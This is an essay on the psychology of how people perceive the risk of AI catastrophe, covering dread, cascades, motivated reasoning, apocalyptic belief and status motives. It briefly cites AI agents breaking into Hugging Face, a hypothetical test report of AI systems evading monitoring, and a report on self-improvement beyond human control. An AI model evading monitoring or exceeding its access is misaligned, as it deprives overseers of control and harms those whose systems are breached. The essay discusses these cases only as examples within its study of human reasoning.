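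According to Slovic, the higher a danger scores on dread, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) adds that the public and the media are very likely to discuss dangers that score high on both factors, while people often underestimate dangers that score low on both. The map therefore predicts a lot of public debate about AI catastrophe and broad support for regulation.

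People who dread an AI catastrophe don't necessarily think it likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* points out that people dread nuclear war but think it fairly unlikely. American opinion on AI looked similar in 2023, when far more adults called extinction risk a global priority than expected extinction soon. But most also worried little about AI, which is hard to reconcile with intense dread. Perhaps they were thinking of everyday tools such as email assistants.

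The map of risks by dread and unfamiliarity may be too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine scales like those used in 1978. Two components again captured almost 80 per cent of the variation, but the first accounted for most of that. It matched dread well and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought each item was. The second didn't match "unknown" cleanly, and newness was related at least as closely to the first component as to the second. AI's place on the dread scale is therefore a better guide to how people will react to it than its place on the "unknown" scale.

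### Why people may be too calm

The same kind of research also gives reasons to expect people to worry too little. People's feelings respond weakly to the number of victims, which psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics replied that the questionnaire also described each number as at most about 2 per cent of all the birds, so respondents may have judged the three losses to be similar.

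But studies that asked about saving human lives gave a similar result. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve funding. If the disease threatened 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. If it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, so each life counted for less when more people were in danger. Someone who thinks this way may feel that a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is not much worse than one that kills 80 million, though it kills a hundred times as many.

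People also underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Most people guessed less than a tenth of that. When Joris Lammers and colleagues corrected the same mistake about the spread of the coronavirus in 2020, American participants became more supportive of social distancing.

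Neither experiment concerned AI, but the argument that AI could speed up its own development depends on this kind of growth. If some measure of AI ability doubled every six months, it would be 64 times higher after three years. A person who expected the first half-year's gain to repeat itself would predict that it would be only seven times higher. This would be an error only if the doubling continued. Many fast-growing things slow down, and a specialist who expects AI progress to level off may still understand exponential growth.

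The availability heuristic can also make people too calm, because an event without precedent offers no examples to recall. Schubert and colleagues cite the argument that people who focus on risks with memorable precedents will neglect new kinds of danger and very rare disasters. A 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues shows how people can come to neglect rare events. Some participants read the probabilities of winning or losing money in a gamble, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons that showed sample outcomes. The second group chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, partly because many had hardly seen them. Someone who samples an option seven times has about a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

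Nobody can live through human extinction and remember it, so no one can judge its likelihood from having experienced it. People instead learn about AI catastrophe from descriptions, and the participants who read descriptions tended to give rare outcomes too much weight. The experiment therefore suggests that people who judge by their own experience of AI should be too calm, while those who judge by what they have read may be too alarmed. People may also ignore risks below a certain probability. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* mentions some evidence that people do not take a yearly risk of one in a million seriously.

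### How one person's alarm becomes everyone's

Most people form their views on AI partly from what others say. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues described how communication can make a danger seem larger or smaller to the public, a process they called the *social amplification of risk*. It begins with an event, such as an accident or a new report. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on the news, each selecting and interpreting it. People respond, for example by protesting or avoiding a product. This hurts companies and prompts new laws, and these effects also become news. Radon gas in homes is an example of a danger that the process can make seem smaller, since it kills many people but attracts little attention.

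The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the usual example. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it brought stricter rules, higher costs and wider opposition to nuclear power. Slovic argued that people took it as a signal that the experts did not have the technology under control. Many may have read the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which also killed nobody, in the same way. A small accident can reveal something about the chance of a large one, so a strong reaction to minor damage isn't necessarily an exaggeration. The word "amplification" implies a true level of risk that society distorts, but specialists don't agree on what that level is for AI.

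In 1999, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described an *availability cascade*, in which each person who voices a belief makes it easier for others to recall and harder for them to contradict. For example, if a petition saying that AI will probably destroy humanity goes round an office, each signature can make the idea more familiar to the next person and make it more awkward for them to disagree.

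1. Anna has read the arguments and signs.
2. Ben has read nothing, but he trusts Anna's judgement and signs too.
3. Carla has a vague feeling that the petition is wrong. She decides that two colleagues are more likely to be right than she is, and adds her name.
4. Dev thinks the petition is nonsense. He signs because he doesn't want to look as if he doesn't care what happens to his colleagues' children.
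5. Elif sees four signatures and takes them for four separate judgements, though only Anna examined the question.

The office now talks about AI at lunch every day, which makes the danger easier to picture and so, by the availability heuristic, makes it seem more likely. Ben, Carla and Elif treat what others say as evidence, which is the informational part of the cascade, while Dev says what will earn approval or avoid disapproval, which is the reputational part. Kuran and Sunstein add that some people, whom they call "availability entrepreneurs", understand this process and try to start a cascade. Their main example was the chemical waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, where they argued that public alarm in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence and helped produce a costly national law on toxic sites.

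Dev's motive affects only what he says in public, not his private opinion. Elif has no motive and is still misled. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed in 1997 that the informational half can arise even when everyone is paid to be right. Their participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenter was using. Each drew one ball in private and then announced a guess to the group. When the first two people named the same urn, the third person's best guess was that urn too, even if her own ball suggested the other. Most participants in this position followed the first two, and sometimes the whole group was wrong.

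A cascade can just as easily reassure people. If Anna had laughed at the petition, Ben and Carla might have laughed too, and Dev would have had no need to pretend. Ruth, the railway planner who laughs along when a colleague calls AI catastrophe science fiction, is taking part in such a cascade. Specialists can be drawn in too. A newcomer to AI research who adopts the p(doom) of respected colleagues is in Ben's position, whether that number is high or low. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence until it is clear how many members worked out the answer for themselves.

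### People who expect the world to end

When people have no experience of a danger, they may fit it into a story they already believe. Many Americans believe that the world will soon end. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026) investigated whether this belief affects how people judge particular dangers. They developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025, after registering their hypothesis and analysis plan, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

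*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 per cent of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Matthew Billet, who led the research, told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people mean the end of the human species, others the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that may lead to a utopia. The 28.9 per cent therefore can't be treated as the share who believe in doom, and the question was not about AI.

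Each participant answered questions about one of five types of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They said how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10 per cent of US national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* (Petrova, 2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) describe how the answers related to the questionnaire's five dimensions of belief.

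| Dimension of belief | What it measures | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Seeing risks as more severe |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or supernatural forces will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
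| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be a good thing | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* notes that the result for closeness contradicts the earlier idea that people stop caring about the future when they expect the end soon. The last row puzzled the researchers, since someone who welcomes the end has little obvious reason to prevent it. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of mostly young evangelical students, participants thought of the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as destruction. This view might explain why people who welcome the end would tolerate danger, but it hardly explains why they would want martial law to avert it.

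Beliefs about the end of the world accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. That is a fair amount for a psychological survey, though most of the variation is due to other things. StudyFinds misleadingly compares these figures with one of less than 6 per cent for political conservatism. That figure measures how well politics explains beliefs about the end of the world, not perceptions of risk.

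Petrova reports that the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. This makes it less likely that anxious or conspiratorial people produced the whole result, but a trait that nobody measured could still explain it.

These results also don't show which belief came first. Someone who expects the end soon may find AI more threatening for that reason, or may have read about AI first and concluded from the threat that humans will soon bring about the end. The answers would be the same in either case. The researchers assigned the risks at random, but not the beliefs, and only an experiment that changed people's beliefs about the end could separate the two explanations. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* shows why such an experiment matters. Across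 six studies, people's general beliefs about the world were consistently linked to how threatening they found a pandemic, but the perceived threat did not change when the researchers tried to shift those beliefs. The attempt may have been too brief to alter a lifelong outlook, or the outlook may not have caused the perceived threat.

The survey also provides little evidence about AI in particular. Only about a fifth of the participants, some 280 people, answered questions about technological risks, and that category combined AI with disinformation. The survey gives limited support to critics who describe fear of AI as a modern form of religious prophecy. Non-religious participants felt the end was further away than the religious groups did, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause it.

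## Motivated reasoning, towards alarm and towards reassurance

Critics on both sides of the AI dispute usually accuse their opponents of believing what they want to believe, rather than of relying on a faulty mental shortcut. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning* and have studied it for decades, mainly in health, politics and climate change. Most accept that it happens, but they disagree about how common it is and how to show that a motive caused a particular belief.

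### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular conclusion. A patient waiting for a test result may have both goals, since she wants an accurate result and hopes it shows she is healthy. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but most people who use the term mean only the directional kind.

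People tend to think harder when they want to be accurate. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions. This happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so, which suggests that they read it more carefully and weren't just trying to look good afterwards. But Kunda notes that people who rely on the availability heuristic often keep doing so even when they have a reason to be accurate.

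People with directional goals believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words. They look for reasons that would convince a neutral observer, but the goal affects which reasons they find. A student who wants to think she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, without noticing that her search was one-sided. If she has failed every exam, though, she will probably have to accept that she won't do well.

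People can reasonably hold a wide range of views on AI catastrophe, since the evidence is incomplete and distinguished scientists disagree. They can cite LeCun if they want to feel safe or Bengio if they want to feel alarmed.

An experiment Kunda published in 1987 shows how wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects the way people judge a danger. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, coffee drinking made no such difference. If the women who drank a lot of coffee had doubted the article simply because they knew more about coffee, men who drank a lot should have doubted it too.

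### One reaction, four explanations

Marek, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, reads a report by an outside safety institute. The company's old system tried to evade monitoring in 40 of 400 test runs, and its new system did so in 30 of 100. The rate has tripled, from 10 to 30 per cent, but Marek tells a friend that the report is nothing to worry about.

| Explanation | Why Marek is not worried | What should change his mind |
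|---|---|---|
| Motive | His savings are in company shares, so he searches the report for flaws until he finds one | Losing his stake in the answer |
| Prior belief | He has seen many alarming test results come to nothing and expects the same again | The same result in better tests |
| Trusted sources | He thinks the institute exaggerates | The same result from a team he trusts |
| Plain error | He compares 30 with 40 and concludes that the new system is safer | A friend who works out the percentages |

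Only the first explanation is motivated reasoning, though the four can combine. For example, Marek may distrust the institute partly because he dislikes what it publishes. He would have said the same thing to his friend in all four cases, so his remark can't be used to tell which explanation is right, though a critic who knows about the shares will be tempted to stop at the first.

It is equally hard to tell why a campaigner accepts the report at once. She may want proof that she was right all along, she may already have thought the system dangerous, or she may trust the institute. She may also have taken the 30 per cent to describe everyday use, when it came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

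### Group loyalty and climate change

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people often judge risks in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group, a form of motivated reasoning called *identity-protective cognition*. Colleagues may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm, but an unpopular opinion could lose them friends.

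In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) compared this idea with a simpler one, that people underestimate the risk of climate change because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate that risk from 0 to 10, and measured their scientific knowledge, skill with numbers and values. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference with individuals gave an average rating of 3.15, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility gave 7.4.

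The disagreement was largest among the people who scored best on the tests, but it should have been smallest among them if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores went with slightly more concern about climate change in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12). Answers about nuclear power showed a similar pattern. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people with more knowledge and skill are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest.

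The difference between the two groups is large, but the evidence that knowledge widens it is weak. A correlation of −0.12 means test scores accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in that group's answers. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not observe loyalty shaping anyone's reasoning. Well-informed people may instead just know more about what their preferred sources say. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed to be tested in experiments.

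### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and three colleagues described such an experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it meant. In one version the table came from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Users of the cream improved less often than the others, at 75 per cent compared with 84 per cent, but the figure of 223 makes the cream look effective.

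Other participants saw the same numbers, but the labels described cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and whether crime there had gone down or up. The researchers swapped the labels for some people, so the correct answer favoured the ban for some participants and counted against it for others.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, as expected. On the handgun question they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and they disagreed along political lines more than people who were bad with numbers. Kahan's group called this *motivated numeracy*. It suggests that clever people on both sides of the AI dispute may be better than others at arguing themselves into what they want to believe.

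Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western Europe*, tested 746 Western Europeans with figures about immigration. Participants' values affected how they read the figures, but those who were good with numbers were no more polarised than the rest. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the American experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They published their hypotheses and methods in advance and recruited enough people to detect the effect, but did not find it.

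Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), had questioned whether an earlier study that failed to find the effect was a convincing replication. That study was by Ballarini and Sloman, who were mainly testing a way to reduce bias. The same objection is harder to make against Persson's team, who set out to repeat the original study. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five papers that did not find the effect, including one from 2023 that took account of complaints about earlier replications. There is therefore no secure basis for saying that intelligence makes people more partisan about risk, whether the risk is climate change or AI.

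### Why a motive is hard to isolate

Even a successful replication would not settle whether people drew a convenient conclusion because they wanted it to be true or because it fit what they already believed. According to Kunda, critics raised this problem in the 1970s. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, raised a similar objection to experiments like Kahan's, which sort people by their politics. People with different politics also have different beliefs about gun bans, and someone who has long thought that bans reduce crime has a reason to look twice at a table that shows the opposite, whatever they want to be true.

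*Bayes's rule*, the mathematical rule for changing one's mind in response to evidence, shows how far the beliefs of two unbiased people can diverge. To get their new odds, a person multiplies the odds they gave a claim before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1. Paul thinks the chance is 1 per cent, or 1 to 99. Both read the same test report, which is three times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Ines's odds become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and Paul's become 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 49 to 72 percentage points, though neither made a mistake. An observer might well accuse Paul of wishful thinking and Ines of scaremongering.

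Distrust of the source can have a similar effect. If Paul believes that the institute would have published an alarming report whatever it found, he learns nothing about the risk from the report and should stay at 1 per cent. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that a person who wants the truth but distrusts climate scientists will respond to a scientific report in much the same way as a person who wants climate change to be false. Most studies cannot distinguish between these two kinds of people.

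Tappin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by first measuring what people believed. They gave Americans imperfect but informative hints about the answers to politically charged questions, then compared each person's new belief with the belief implied by Bayes's rule. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking ended up closer to that belief, and there was little sign that their thinking made them more partisan, though partisans may still have been biased.

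Researchers can also assign the motive at random. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same documents and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants when they knew their roles before reading, and about $7,000 more when they learned their roles only afterward. Knowing their side while reading changed how people interpreted the evidence. Prior beliefs about motorcycle accidents cannot explain this, because the roles were assigned at random.

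A similar experiment on AI could give some participants shares in an AI company and others shares in, say, a supermarket chain. If both groups read the same safety report and the first group found it less alarming, that would be good evidence that money affects beliefs about AI risk.

### Motives for reassurance

Most people don't want AI to kill them, so the simplest prediction is that motivated reasoning makes them underestimate the danger. Psychologists call the tendency to expect a better future than the facts support *optimism bias*. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than others to experience bad events, such as a drinking problem, and more likely to experience good ones, such as owning a home.

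A whole class can't be safer than average, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this result doesn't prove many students were mistaken, because accurate answers could produce it too. Suppose 5 students in 100 will get a disease and everyone knows who they are. The 95 healthy students correctly rate their risk as far below average, at −3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the other five correctly answer +3. The class average is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism although nobody is wrong.

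In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported another kind of evidence, that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Harris, Hahn and others replied that this too could be a statistical artefact, and Sharot's side has defended the finding. Either way, Weinstein's comparisons have little bearing on extinction, because nobody can coherently expect it to happen only to other people, as a smoker might with cancer. Optimism about AI would have to mean underestimating the danger to everyone, which his study did not measure.

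People can also protect themselves from bad news by not finding out. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, an incurable and fatal brain disorder, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it tended to plan for things like retirement as though they were healthy.

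Such information avoidance may be common with AI, since most people can do as little about a catastrophe as about a faulty gene. Bengio's memory of looking the other way in 2019 fits this pattern. But many people ignore news about AI safety because it bores them. Those avoiding it out of fear are the ones who would read it if they were sure the news was good.

People in the industry also have a motive in their money and careers. The experiments with coffee drinkers and plaintiffs make it plausible that an engineer with valuable shares would scrutinize evidence that AI is safe less closely than evidence that it isn't. But many people in the industry signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, which could lower the value of their shares. Financial interest therefore doesn't decide what everyone in the industry believes or says, though it may have influenced colleagues who did not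 sign.

### Motives for alarm

It is less obvious why anyone would want to believe in a catastrophe. Apart from status, the most likely motive is that the belief helps people oppose something they already dislike. Kahan and colleagues describe people who blame commerce and industry for social inequality, and so like to think these activities are dangerous and deserve restriction. Someone who resents technology companies for their wealth, or for training AI on artists' work without permission, could welcome the claim that the companies' products might kill everyone.

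A threat to someone's work could have the same effect. A translator who is losing clients to AI has a reason to want it stopped, and the risk of human extinction is a stronger argument for stopping it than her lost income. But resentment could just as easily lead her to dismiss the danger. A system that could wipe out humanity must be extremely capable, and she may prefer to think that the companies are selling an overrated product that translates badly. Some of the industry's angriest critics take this view.

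Loyalty can also push people towards either alarm or reassurance. A member of a campaign against AI may lose friends if she decides that the danger is small, and an engineer in an optimistic laboratory may lose friends if he decides that it is large. Someone who has spent twenty years warning of catastrophe, or calling the idea silly, would find it painful to take it back.

There are so many possible motives that a critic can always find one to explain an opponent's belief after the fact. A claim about motives is testable only if it predicts who will believe what. For example, if losing work motivates alarm, translators who are losing work should give a higher probability of extinction than equally well-informed translators whose jobs are safe.

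By early 2025, research on attitudes to AI offered little evidence about such predictions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was "almost absent" from the empirical work. Nearly 60 per cent of the studies relied on surveys, which can show that worried people also fear for their jobs but not which worry came first. Only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, in which researchers can change one thing and measure its effect. Biały and colleagues finished collecting studies in March 2025.

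### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI by 2025, which suggests that identity-protective cognition does not explain much of the public's concern. If it did, Americans should be divided by party, as they are over climate change. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. The gap closed mostly because more Democrats had become concerned.

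The 2021 gap was the reverse of what Kahan's climate findings might suggest, because suspicion of industry is more common on the left. But party is only a rough guide to the values he measured. The average members of his hierarchical and egalitarian groups were both independents, the first leaning Republican and the second Democratic.

In Pew's polls, the share of all Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and then hardly changed. That timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that Democrats turned against AI when technology executives drew closer to Donald Trump around his return to office in January 2025. A more likely explanation for most of the rise is that people tried the technology or heard a lot more about it after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

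In 2025, Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Partisans often trust the government more when their own party is running it, so this gap may reflect attitudes to Trump more than views about AI.

Pew's question about daily life is also a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, and these polls predate the incidents and open letters of summer 2026. If the parties take opposite sides on slowing AI down, Kahan's theory predicts that their supporters will start to disagree about how dangerous AI is.

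### The flood that never came

A person who has publicly predicted a disaster has a motive to keep believing in it after the date has passed. The classic example is a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

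*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the failure strengthened the group's faith. Early on 21 December, with no saucers in sight, Martin received a message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Followers who had avoided reporters now called them. Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. One follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had lost his job over the prophecy. He told Riecken that night, "I can't afford to doubt", a clear example of a directional goal.

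The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, uses them to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been looking for converts for months. Laughead had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, and Martin's followers were planning a book of her teachings.

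Kelly also shows that the psychologists treated similar events differently depending on the date. When a cemetery plot salesman called in early December, Martin and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour, but the psychologists still described the group as doing little to recruit. When an air force sergeant visited on 18 December, Martin lectured him for an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented this as evidence of a new effort to win converts.

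Riecken's own conduct is even more damaging, because a study in which a researcher provokes the crucial events cannot show how believers behave when left alone. Martin believed that Riecken, known as "Brother Henry", had special spiritual importance, and he played along. After the saucers failed to arrive, he ridiculed her first attempt at an explanation. He then told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help, which prompted Laughead's speech about not being able to afford doubt. Martin wrote the message that called off the flood only after Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone.

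The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, perhaps to avoid admitting a mistake, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs. Kelly answers that they believed in aliens before they met, so only continued belief in the flood would count. On his evidence, they dropped the dated prediction but kept the outlook behind it.

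Other groups have mostly reacted as Martin's did in Kelly's account. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and found no burst of recruiting after its predicted catastrophe failed to happen. A Baha'i group that made a similar prediction lost members and enthusiasm. Some scholars of religion have concluded that movements often survive such failures, but Kelly points out that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that disappeared.

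The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one book, but a standard laboratory test of it has also been called into question. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories in 19 countries asked 4,898 people to write essays. Some argued against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others did so with little choice. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose freely will shift their opinion more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. People who argued against their own view shifted more than people who wrote on a neutral topic, but they may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

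A forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about AI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also used the flood story from *When Prophecy Fails* as a source for an essay on how groups become more extreme. He suggested that the doubters leave first after a setback. If five members are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent sure of a belief, their average is 60 per cent. When the two least certain leave, the average rises to 80, although nobody has become more convinced. This can happen whether or not Martin's group is a good example, so growing fervour in a movement isn't proof of motivated reasoning by its members.

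People who warn of AI catastrophe rarely face a test as clear as Martin's. Hubinger's forecast for the next decade was only a probability, so if humanity is still here in 2036, he can fairly say he never called extinction certain. Specialists who dismiss the danger face clearer tests when they predict what AI won't be able to do by a certain date. If a system does it by then, they too may be tempted to decide the ability was never important.

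## Status, distinction and sincere belief

Some critics think people warn of AI catastrophe because the warning makes them look important. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, though mostly on topics unrelated to AI. Critics also tend to mix this idea with accusations about money and group loyalty, which need different evidence.

### What the critics say

In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nobody can calculate the probability of a very rare disaster, so any figure mostly shows how confident its author feels. He thought a "market among social commentators for gravitas" pushes such figures up, because people who predict disaster seem serious and responsible, while people who stay calm seem naive. In a 2023 exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he added that people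 who worry about AI belong to a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower", which he thinks tempts them into long chains of abstract reasoning that end up far from experience.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, went further in a 2023 essay. He thinks scientists who build AI and also warn about it are professing guilt in order to boast, as John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. He says safety researchers are paid to raise alarm, and he compares the movement to California's apocalyptic cults. He also borrows a distinction that economists draw from the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States, between "Baptists", who sincerely want a restriction, and "bootleggers", who profit from it, for example because it keeps out their competitors.

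In The Batch, Ng lists people with an incentive to raise alarm about AI, including entrepreneurs who use the supposed danger to interest investors and people who hope to sell help in complying with new safety laws. He also describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to lie, in which someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise, and becomes more alarmist over time. Ng says he has seen this happen, but he names no cases.

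In June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He compared this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport argues that the companies must stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

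These critics describe at least four motives, which predict different things.

| Motive | What the warner gains | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Other people's respect | More alarm where audiences admire it, less where they mock it |
| Uniqueness | A feeling of being different from the crowd | The belief loses its appeal as it becomes common |
| Money | Pay, investment or protection from competitors | Alarm starts after the profit does |
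| Belonging | Acceptance by a group | People match the views around them, alarmed or calm |

The desire to be unique and the desire to belong have opposite effects on whether people agree with others. A person may have both desires, wanting to differ from the public and agree with her friends, but a critic who cites whichever one fits can explain any amount of agreement or disagreement.

The financial motive is the easiest to check against dates. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023) argues that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, advertises his products by calling them frightening. It also mentions that in 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, Altman was already talking about AI that attacks humanity and about his private stock of guns, gold and gas masks. In early 2015, before he helped found the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat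 to humanity's survival. OpenAI may well benefit from his warnings now, but they can't have begun as a way to sell its products.

Andreessen's charge that pay influences safety researchers' beliefs also depends on when they formed those beliefs. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, so many safety researchers would be alarmed even if their salaries had no influence on them. To support his charge, Andreessen would need to show that people became alarmed after they were hired. The same charge applies to engineers and investors on the other side, who often have far more money at stake.

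### Looking competent by mentioning danger

Pinker's claim about gravitas is that audiences think better of people who warn them, and that commentators issue warnings for that reason. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, tested something close to the first part. They showed Americans pairs of product descriptions, supposedly written by different employees, that differed mainly in one sentence. One description of an Amazon trek mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

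Of the 111 people who took long enough to have read the texts, 73 per cent thought the writer who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 22 per cent chose the other writer. The split was 69 to 26 per cent in favour of the writer who mentioned that a computer program might damage the hard disk, and 56 to 41 in favour of the one who mentioned that a stew turns bitter if it simmers too long. Boyer and Parren set the chance level at one in three because people could also answer "don't know", but hardly anyone did, so one in two is a fairer benchmark. By that standard, the stew result could be luck, but the other two results are clear.

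In a second study the other writer also gave bad news, complaining that the program's manual was complicated, but 73 per cent of people still preferred the one who warned about the hard disk. Bad news alone therefore did not have the same effect as a warning of danger. When the researchers also asked about honesty and pleasantness, people rated the writer who mentioned danger as more competent but less pleasant, and overall no more honest.

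The warning's advantage also appeared only after readers had seen a description without one. When 69 people read the descriptions one at a time, they rated the first one they saw about equally useful whether it contained a warning (an average of 5.4 out of 7) or not (5.5). A television debate between a warner and an optimist gives viewers that kind of comparison.

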